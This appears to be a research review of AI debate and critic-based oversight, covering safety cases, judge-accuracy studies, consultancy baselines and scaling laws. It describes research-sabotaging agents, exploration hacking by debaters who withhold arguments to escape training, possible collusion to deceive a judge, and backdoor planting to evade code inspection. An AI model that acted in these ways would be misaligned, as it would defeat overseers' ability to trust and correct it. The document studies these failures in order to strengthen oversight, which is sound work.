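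A judge can reach the correct verdict and still come away with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can ensure the right verdict and accurate statements without controlling what else the debate conveys. For instance, a debate might correctly establish that a code fix works while its choice of evidence suggests that the whole checkout has been tested. Barnes and Christiano partly addressed misleading implications by letting the debaters dispute whether a set of true claims supports the answer, which protects the verdict but not the judge's other beliefs.

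### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

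The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. Debates cover each of the agent's actions as well as the paper. The paper goes through several debates and must pass all of them before anyone uses it. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three independent ones would be 0.1%. A systematic error by the judge would remove most of that protection, because the paper could pass all three for the same reason.

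The safety case rests on four claims:

| Claim | What it assumes | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game | Such a strategy is within reach of limited models, and training finds it | That training finds it, and that the agent does not hold back |
| An agent that plays this way is rarely wrong | Obfuscated arguments don't win, arguments are stable, and judges have few systematic errors | That real research questions allow stable arguments, and that judges are accurate enough |
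| The error rate stays low in use | Debates and retraining continue throughout deployment | That retraining is frequent enough and correctly set up |
| The remaining errors cannot cause serious harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate | How many bad actions it takes, and that the runs stay isolated |

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. A debater might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The debater would then seem to have finished learning when it had not. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that she was not holding back.

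For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge check every leaf of the resulting tree. For the claim to hold, debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and those answers have to be right. The prover-estimator theorem now supports the first condition for stable arguments but leaves the second open. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend step by step. A debater could also use a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only separate leaves would miss it.

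The fourth claim involves comparing the number of bad actions an agent is expected to take with the number that sabotage requires. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs on 0.1% of them takes ten bad actions on average, which is tolerable if sabotage requires 50 but not if it requires three. Since nobody can tell which errors the debates will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume each one does as much harm as possible.

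They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even if researchers closed all of these gaps, the argument would apply only where a few mistakes are tolerable. When a single action can do severe damage, retraining afterwards comes too late, and the third and fourth claims both fail.

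## Experiments in which the judge knows less than the debaters

Researchers testing debate as a form of oversight need a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Between 2022 and 2024, they mostly created this gap by limiting the judge's access to a text. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters can read the story, the judge sees little or none of it, and researchers check the verdict against an answer key. The models in these studies are now old, so the comparisons between formats are more useful than the accuracy figures.

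### Four studies of the same kind of question

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had experienced writers defend the right answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to look through the arguments, excerpts and story. They also judged questions with only the story and excerpts, and with only the story. They did best with only the story and excerpts.

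The writers in the earlier experiment had not responded to each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired writers to rebut those arguments. They also kept only the better-performing half of their 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges were still slightly more accurate without arguments, though the difference was not significant. When the scoring gave them a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, they chose the wrong answer 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

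In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, who could read only the arguments and any passages the debaters quoted. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. The judge could also ask questions and end the debate at any point. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, then repeated both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

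Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, but all their debaters were models. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Both people and models judged the debates.

| Study | What the judge could read of the story | Rounds | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
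| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it for 90 seconds, plus excerpts | 1 | 68–72% | Not tested | 72–74% with excerpts, 63–70% without |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it for up to 5 minutes, plus excerpts | 2 | 72% | Not tested | 75% with excerpts |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quoted passages | 2.7 on average | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quoted passages | 3.8 on average | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
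| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quoted passages | 3 | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quoted passages | 3 | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The ranges in the first row cover three groups of questions. The two-turn judges abstained on 7% to 8% of questions, which count here as incorrect. Michael and colleagues did not separately test judges without arguments, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

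### Why the later debates helped

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differs from the 2022 results. Their judges could not skim the story, the judges could question the debaters, and the debaters always had to expect another round in which an opponent might expose a lie.

The main reason is probably that the judges couldn't read the story, so they depended on the debaters for all the evidence. The 2022 judges could look for the answer themselves, and the excerpts helped them find where to look. Questioning the debaters and adding rounds seem to matter less. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which trained debaters on QuALITY, also found no difference in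 judge accuracy between one turn and two.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the arguments matter, or only the quotations, by removing each in turn. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments of any kind seemed to help the debater with the wrong answer. On these questions, then, much of the benefit of debate comes from having two opponents search the story for evidence.

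Competition between the debaters still matters, because consultants could quote the story too, and a consultant defending a wrong answer leaves out the passages that contradict it. In Khan and colleagues' study, 74% of human judges' mistakes in consultancy involved failing to get key evidence from such a consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes.

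It is less clear why GPT-4's debates did not help in 2023 when model debates did in 2024. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for debate to show results. The 2023 transcripts partly support this. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It also argued poorly for wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one, which made consultancy look unusually good.

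But debate already beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, which used GPT-4 without selecting the most persuasive arguments. The 2023 comparison was also small, with 87 debates and 76 consultancies, so debate's two-point deficit is compatible with a true advantage of about 10 points.

Accuracy also hides how costly the judges' confident mistakes were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

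S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 before the penalty for length. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored better by declining to judge.

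### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY after debate had failed on other benchmarks. GPT-4 had judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks where it had the same information as the debaters. Judging debates made it less accurate than answering alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either. One difficulty was that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer to a maths or exam question. A concession makes the judge's task easy, but it doesn't show that debate would expose a model that kept defending the wrong answer.

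Kenton and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that helped to answer the question. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered logic puzzles, science and general exam questions, common misconceptions, and school maths problems with short programs as the candidate answers. The sixth combined text and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models of differing strength acted as judges.

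| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image task, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). GPT-3.5's gain is therefore the only significant one among the five comparisons in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and with that many comparisons, a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage relative to the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small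 benefit or none on these tasks.

Every judge, including Gemma, was more accurate when it read the article and answered directly than when it judged a debate with the article hidden. Khan and colleagues found the same with GPT-4-Turbo, which reached 92.5% accuracy with the story, 76% with a debate, and 48% with neither. Debate therefore closed about 63% of the gap between having no help and having the text. For evaluating agents, this suggests giving the judge the full record of the agent's work whenever the judge can handle it, rather than having debaters select from it.

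When the judge can see all the evidence, its own reasoning can limit its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Neither adding rounds nor picking the most persuasive of four arguments significantly changed accuracy, and asking judges to reason before the verdict tended to lower it or have no effect. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied this harder setting again, with a critic checking answers in code and logic.

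### Consultants who must defend a wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, including those where it did not beat the judge answering alone. They say consultancy is probably a weak baseline, which makes this result less impressive. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right on exactly 50% of questions, however much the consultant knows.

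Michael and colleagues chose consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, to represent the worst case of training on people's ratings, where a model learns to sound right instead of being right. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In ordinary use, however, a model usually gives its best answer, which may be right far more than half the time.

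Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed a different baseline, in which the consultant chooses its own side. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so a judge could score 84% on those questions by always agreeing with the consultant.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the baseline matters. A judge accepts 95% of a consultant's right answers and rejects 15% of its wrong ones. In an open debate, where one side also chooses its answer, the same judge accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones.

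| Format | Share of proposed answers that are right | Judge's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with an assigned side | 50% | 55% | 42.5 |
| Open consultancy | 84% | 82% | 13.6 |
| Open debate | 84% | 79% | 8 |

Debate is 24 points more accurate than the first baseline and 3 points less accurate than the second, although the judge responds to consultants the same way in both baselines. Debate accepts fewer wrong answers than open consultancy but rejects more right ones.

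The actual results followed a similar pattern. When the article was hidden from them, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. However, when the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer, judges noticed the error much more often in open debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this the more important result for training.

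For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues selected existing consultancies in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model gave when asked directly. The consultants had no training in persuasion and did not choose their side strategically. In a comment on the post presenting the study, Roger questioned whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it believes. He had also proposed trusting the consultant once it was trained. Success would then depend on the accuracy of the consultant's own answers after training, which an experiment without training cannot measure.

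Akbir Khan, first author on the 2024 QuALITY study, argued that non-expert judges are unlikely to detect a lie when they hear only one side. For example, a consultant could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge might accept either. In a debate, the judge reads both arguments and has to choose between them, so the judge can compare the weaker one with the stronger one.

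The right consultancy baseline depends on the purpose. A developer worried about a deceptive model learns something from assigned consultancy. A developer deciding whether to add a critic to an honest but fallible agent should compare debate with open consultancy and with direct grading.

### As the gap in ability grows

Gemma did not benefit from strong debaters, which suggests that a judge can be too weak for debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success depends on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They gave each of 13 models one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared these with its Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. Each debate had three rounds, and the judge could not see any source article.

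They assume that skill at a game, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂, where α is the skill gained per point of general ability.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because there is nothing left to gain.

On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues attributed this to the adversarial format, presumably because a better liar also faces a better opponent. They found similar patterns on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with capability. This roughly matches Kenton and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly. It also suggests that a developer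 would gain more from improving the judge than from limiting the debaters' capability.

A developer might oversee a much stronger model in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps with a 75% chance each have a 56% chance of both succeeding. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each gap in strength between the trusted model and the strongest one. At a gap of 400 points, where Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time, the best chance of success with debate was 51.7%, only slightly better than the 50% a judge would achieve by picking a side at random.

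The other games tested gave much lower figures at the same gap, including 10.0% for code inspection, a form of direct grading in which the task is to detect a backdoor that a model has planted in a program. Debate's figure is about five times as high, but the two are not directly comparable because a random player almost never wins the other games. Stronger attackers won more often at planting backdoors, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

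The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, and the debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

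## One critic checking answers in code and logic

Kenton and colleagues found little benefit from debate in 2024 when the judge could see all the evidence. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate again with stronger models and a format close to how a developer might check an agent's output. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, works through it and says whether it agrees. Both then speak in two more rounds. A weaker judge model reads the task, the answer and the speeches, then labels the answer right or wrong.

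The code tasks were 976 problems from *CodeContests+* (2025), a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests for checking answers. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that even an enlarged version of these tests rejected only 89% of incorrect programs, so some answers that counted as right were probably wrong. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the exact grid for a new input.

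Elasky and colleagues compared direct grading and open consultancy, in which only the proposer argues, with two formats that include the critic. In the first, called "one critique" here, the judge reads the answer and the critic's opening statement. The second, full debate, adds the later speeches.

### Gains on three pairings out of five

Most of the answers were right, so accuracy would flatter a judge that accepted everything. With Qwen3.5-122B as the proposer on code, such a judge would be right 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For each of the two classes,

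F1 = 2c / (2c + e),

where c is the number of correct verdicts on answers in that class and e is the judge's total number of errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, or 0.42 overall.

Scaled to 1,000 answers, the published error rates for Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge give these counts:

| Format | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
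|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 690 | 47 | 170 | 93 |
| Open consultancy | 702 | 35 | 160 | 103 |
| One critique | 703 | 34 | 79 | 184 |
| Full debate | 703 | 34 | 87 | 176 |

In full debate the judge makes 34 + 87 = 121 errors. F1 is 1,406 / 1,527 = 0.92 for right answers and 352 / 473 = 0.74 for wrong ones, for an average of 0.83. The same calculation for consultancy gives 0.88 and 0.51, so most of debate's improvement over consultancy is on wrong answers.

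The next table gives macro-F1 for all five pairings, from a rewritten forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Proposer and critic / judge | Tasks solved alone | Direct grading | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% / 65% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 63% / 13% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
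| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 61% / 29% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% / 59% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 65% / 52% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points (hundredths of macro-F1) on each of the first two pairings and by 15.7 on the third. The logic results are imprecise because they come from only 120 puzzles, with 95% intervals of about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. On the last two pairings the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, but the experiment could have missed a true gain of 3 to 5 points there.

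Where debate helped, false acceptances as a share of all verdicts were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than with consultancy, and false rejections changed little. The share of wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted fell from 61% to 33%. Opus 4.5 still accepted 47% of wrong answers after a full debate.

Opus 4.5 was too strict when it graded alone, and 21% of its verdicts were false rejections. One critique cut false rejections to under 1% but raised false acceptances from 16% to 19%. Overall, the judge was much more accurate with the critique than with direct grading.

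The rewritten post adds maths problems, on which debate beat consultancy for two of three pairings, but consultancy did worse than direct grading for all three. Compared with direct grading, full debate gained 5 points with Qwen3.5-122B, made no difference with gpt-oss-120B and lost 5 points with Qwen3.5-35B. Maths problems with only a final answer to check are also an awkward test, because a critic could fairly attack the reasoning behind a correct answer and lead the judge to the wrong verdict. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues saw proposers reach the right number through an unproved step.

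The gains on code and logic reverse an earlier result. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges who read only the answers usually did at least as well as judges who read arguments. They used weaker models, such as GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and attributed the results to judges believing any plausible argument. The May paper attributes the worst of those results to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the coding benchmark. The models, tasks and main format all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most.

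### A critic that grades better, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why results differ between pairings. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of repeating it.

How much a critic helps depends on how much better it is than the judge at checking answers. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of them didn't help. The table compares each judge's macro-F1 in direct grading with the critic's own, calculated here from the published error rates. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

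| Proposer and critic | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge checks, direct grading | Judge checks, one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 61% | 25% |

Elasky and colleagues call the gpt-oss critic's disadvantage slight, but it is about 6 points based on their error rates. The critic was a less accurate grader than the judge it was supposed to help.

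The problem "Construct a tree" gives an example of grading with and without a critique. The program has to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching all the other nodes directly to the root. The proposer's code ruled out only sums below n. Grading alone, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs from the problem, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. With the critique, it derived the lower bound itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

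The gpt-oss judge failed on an easier case. The proposer's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer is 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge wrote out a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The checking rates need some caution because they come from a questionnaire that Claude Opus filled in after reading each transcript, and no person has checked its labels. Claude Opus also assessed judges from its own model family and gave them nearly perfect marks. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, which is too small to explain a fall from 67% to 16% but makes the differences among the three successful pairings meaningless.

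In all five pairings, the two conditions also either both held or both failed, so these few results cannot show whether both are necessary or whether stronger models are just better at everything involved.

Even a judge that checks a claim can follow the critic too readily. In the rewritten post, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues still suspect the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" a better grader's opinion.

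The macro-F1 scores fit that suspicion, because a judge with a critique scores about the same as the critic alone (0.85 and 0.86 for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing). A developer who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict and drop the judge. Keeping the judge makes sense when the stronger model might not report honestly, as in scalable oversight. But the judge then has to catch the critic's mistakes, which it did poorly here.

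Most of those mistakes were missed flaws. Depending on the pairing, critics endorsed a wrong answer on 7% to 20% of all tasks, usually after accepting the proposer's view of the problem. Critics raised false objections on under 2% of logic tasks, but on 3% to 11% of code tasks. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that cannot run the program may well believe such a trace.

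### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt

The 14-point gain on the first pairing depends on how well the judge does without a critic. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example before deciding. These instructions sometimes caused errors. On one problem, the proposer and critic both correctly described a working program, but the judge reported a nonexistent bug that the line above had already ruled out. Elasky and colleagues therefore repeated the judging with a shorter prompt, and also with Qwen3.5-122B, the model behind the proposer and critic, as the judge.

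| Judge and prompt | Direct grading | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Scores hardly changed in the formats with a critic but rose in the others. Full debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with the simpler prompt alone, to 3.3 with the stronger judge alone, and to 1.9 with both. The 1.9-point lead is not statistically significant. For the weaker judge, 7.3 points is a fairer estimate of the critic's contribution than 14.0, because the original prompt was hurting that judge's performance.

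One critique kept a significant lead over direct grading in all four rows, though the lead shrank from 18.5 points to about 5 with the stronger judge. In that case the judge and the critic are the same model, so the critic has no advantage in general ability, but it still graded better, at 0.86 against 0.79 or 0.80. Elasky and colleagues note that the two roles had different instructions, which may explain some of the difference. Giving the judge the critic's instructions would be easy to try before adding another model call.

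With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, a shorter prompt lowered macro-F1 by 2 to 7 points in every format, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts that the software could not read.

### One critique did the work of a debate

On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of tasks, and neither version had a significant advantage. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, changed its verdicts more often. The later speeches moved 104 of them from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, without making the judge more accurate overall.

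So a developer labelling finished answers like these can skip the speeches after the first critique. The result doesn't cover rebuttals during training, where they shape what the debaters learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran an experiment that falls between these two cases and found some benefit from rebuttals. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate many answers, critiques and rebuttals per question, then selected the answers most likely to persuade a weak judge. Adding a rebuttal made the selected answers more accurate on coding problems and on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs. The main experiment had only 28 questions. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one. The rebuttals may therefore have had more to correct than those in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

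A debate also gives the judge more text and uses more computation than a consultancy. To test whether that explained the gain, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend their own answer, and the judge assessed both. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which was not a significant change. With Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

This shows that more one-sided argument does not replace a critic on code, but it leaves open whether a critique is the best use of the extra computation. The second consultant defended a different answer, so the first was not checked again. A fairer comparison would be a second direct grade of the same answer, ideally from the stronger model. Elasky and colleagues ran the doubled version only on the two Qwen pairings and left the logic puzzles for later work.

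### Objections from other researchers

The critic is free to agree, and a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected under the forum post that the method sounds like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. He argued that scalable oversight research needs to test opponents who are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was collaborative and said they planned to train models on both collaborative and adversarial debate. A scaffolded grader is enough for a developer who only wants better grades, but the findings are limited to debaters that are not trying to fool the judge.

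The same researcher worried that macro-F1 favors judges that accept and reject about equally often. Suppose two judges guess at random, one accepting half of the answers and the other 90%. If half the answers are right, the first gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, so it could score lower for that reason alone.

Elasky and colleagues replied with two checks. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, they calculated what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score, and got 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. The bias therefore explains about 1 of the 14 points. They also used Youden's J,

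J = share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1,

which is 0 for any judge that guesses. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant on all three successful pairings. Plain accuracy rose too, by 7.6 points for Qwen and about 11 for Gemini and Opus. That settles the objection for these results.

J is also the more useful measure for comparing agents. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference a judge measures between two agents' success rates is the true difference multiplied by J. From the counts per 1,000 answers, J is 0.29 for direct grading and 0.65 for one critique. If one agent's true success rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, direct grading would show a gap of about 3 points and one critique a gap of 6.5, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents. Unlike macro-F1,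 J does not change with the share of right answers in the sample.

Another commenter pointed out that the proposer, critic and judge always came from one model family and might share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the documents and programs found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model was no better than the original.

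### A test before adopting debate

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. With the comparisons above added, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect outputs from the agent that the judge will actually grade, and have people or reliable tests label them right or wrong.
2. Have the judge grade each output directly, and have the critic agree or disagree with it. Calculate J for each. If the critic's is no higher, keep direct grading.
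3. Show the judge one critique per output and calculate J again. If it hardly rises, the judge is not using the critic.
4. Look separately at the outputs where the critic was wrong, and read some of the judge's explanations. A judge that follows the critic's mistakes adds no protection.
5. Compare the result with the critic's verdict alone, and with direct grading by the strongest model the developer trusts.

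The sample needs enough wrong outputs to measure a critique's effect precisely. In the Qwen example, one critique cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 65% to 30%. With 20 wrong outputs, the margin of error on that drop would be about 29 points, and with 100 it would be about 13. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, finding 100 wrong outputs takes about 1,000 labels.

On easy tasks, direct grading may leave a critic almost nothing to catch. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review short Python and Java programs. When grading directly, they accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs. When they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs, instead of 3.7% with direct grading.

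Labels also need checking. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that an audit had passed as correct, so the original scoring had penalised reviewers for rejecting them. A developer should look at the outputs where the critic and the label disagree before concluding that the critic invents objections.

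## How human and model judges respond to a debate

Carro and colleagues tested both human and model judges, since people may respond to arguments differently from models. They recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, because a judge can reach the right verdict just by having known the answer beforehand. Their study covers 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from models.

### What people changed their minds about

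The questions concern ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Each topic has a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that follow from them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe that in the 1970s the United States did no more than fund research into supersonic passenger flight. In fact it banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

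Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Each person read one debate or questioned one consultant. Before and after, they picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half started with the true general belief.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. More people changed their answers with a consultant, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. After a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away. Confidence rose by 16 points with a consultant and 10 with a debate, even though accuracy did not improve with a consultant.

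The debate group happened to start low, with 38 of 92 people right, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing for a group that size. But if people had ignored the debate and guessed again, about half of those 38 would have abandoned their right answer, and only 4 did. So the debates helped, though about four people in ten still ended with the wrong answer.

It is less clear whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements, then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not significantly better than chance.

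Human judges were right more often when they were more confident after the debate. In a pooled sample, they were right 61% of the time, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. With a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, and only 28% of the verdicts qualified. A developer who uses human judges could accept the confident verdicts and get a second opinion on the others.

### Why the human and model gains are hard to compare

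Model judges started with far more right answers, probably because the facts were in their training data. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
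| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |

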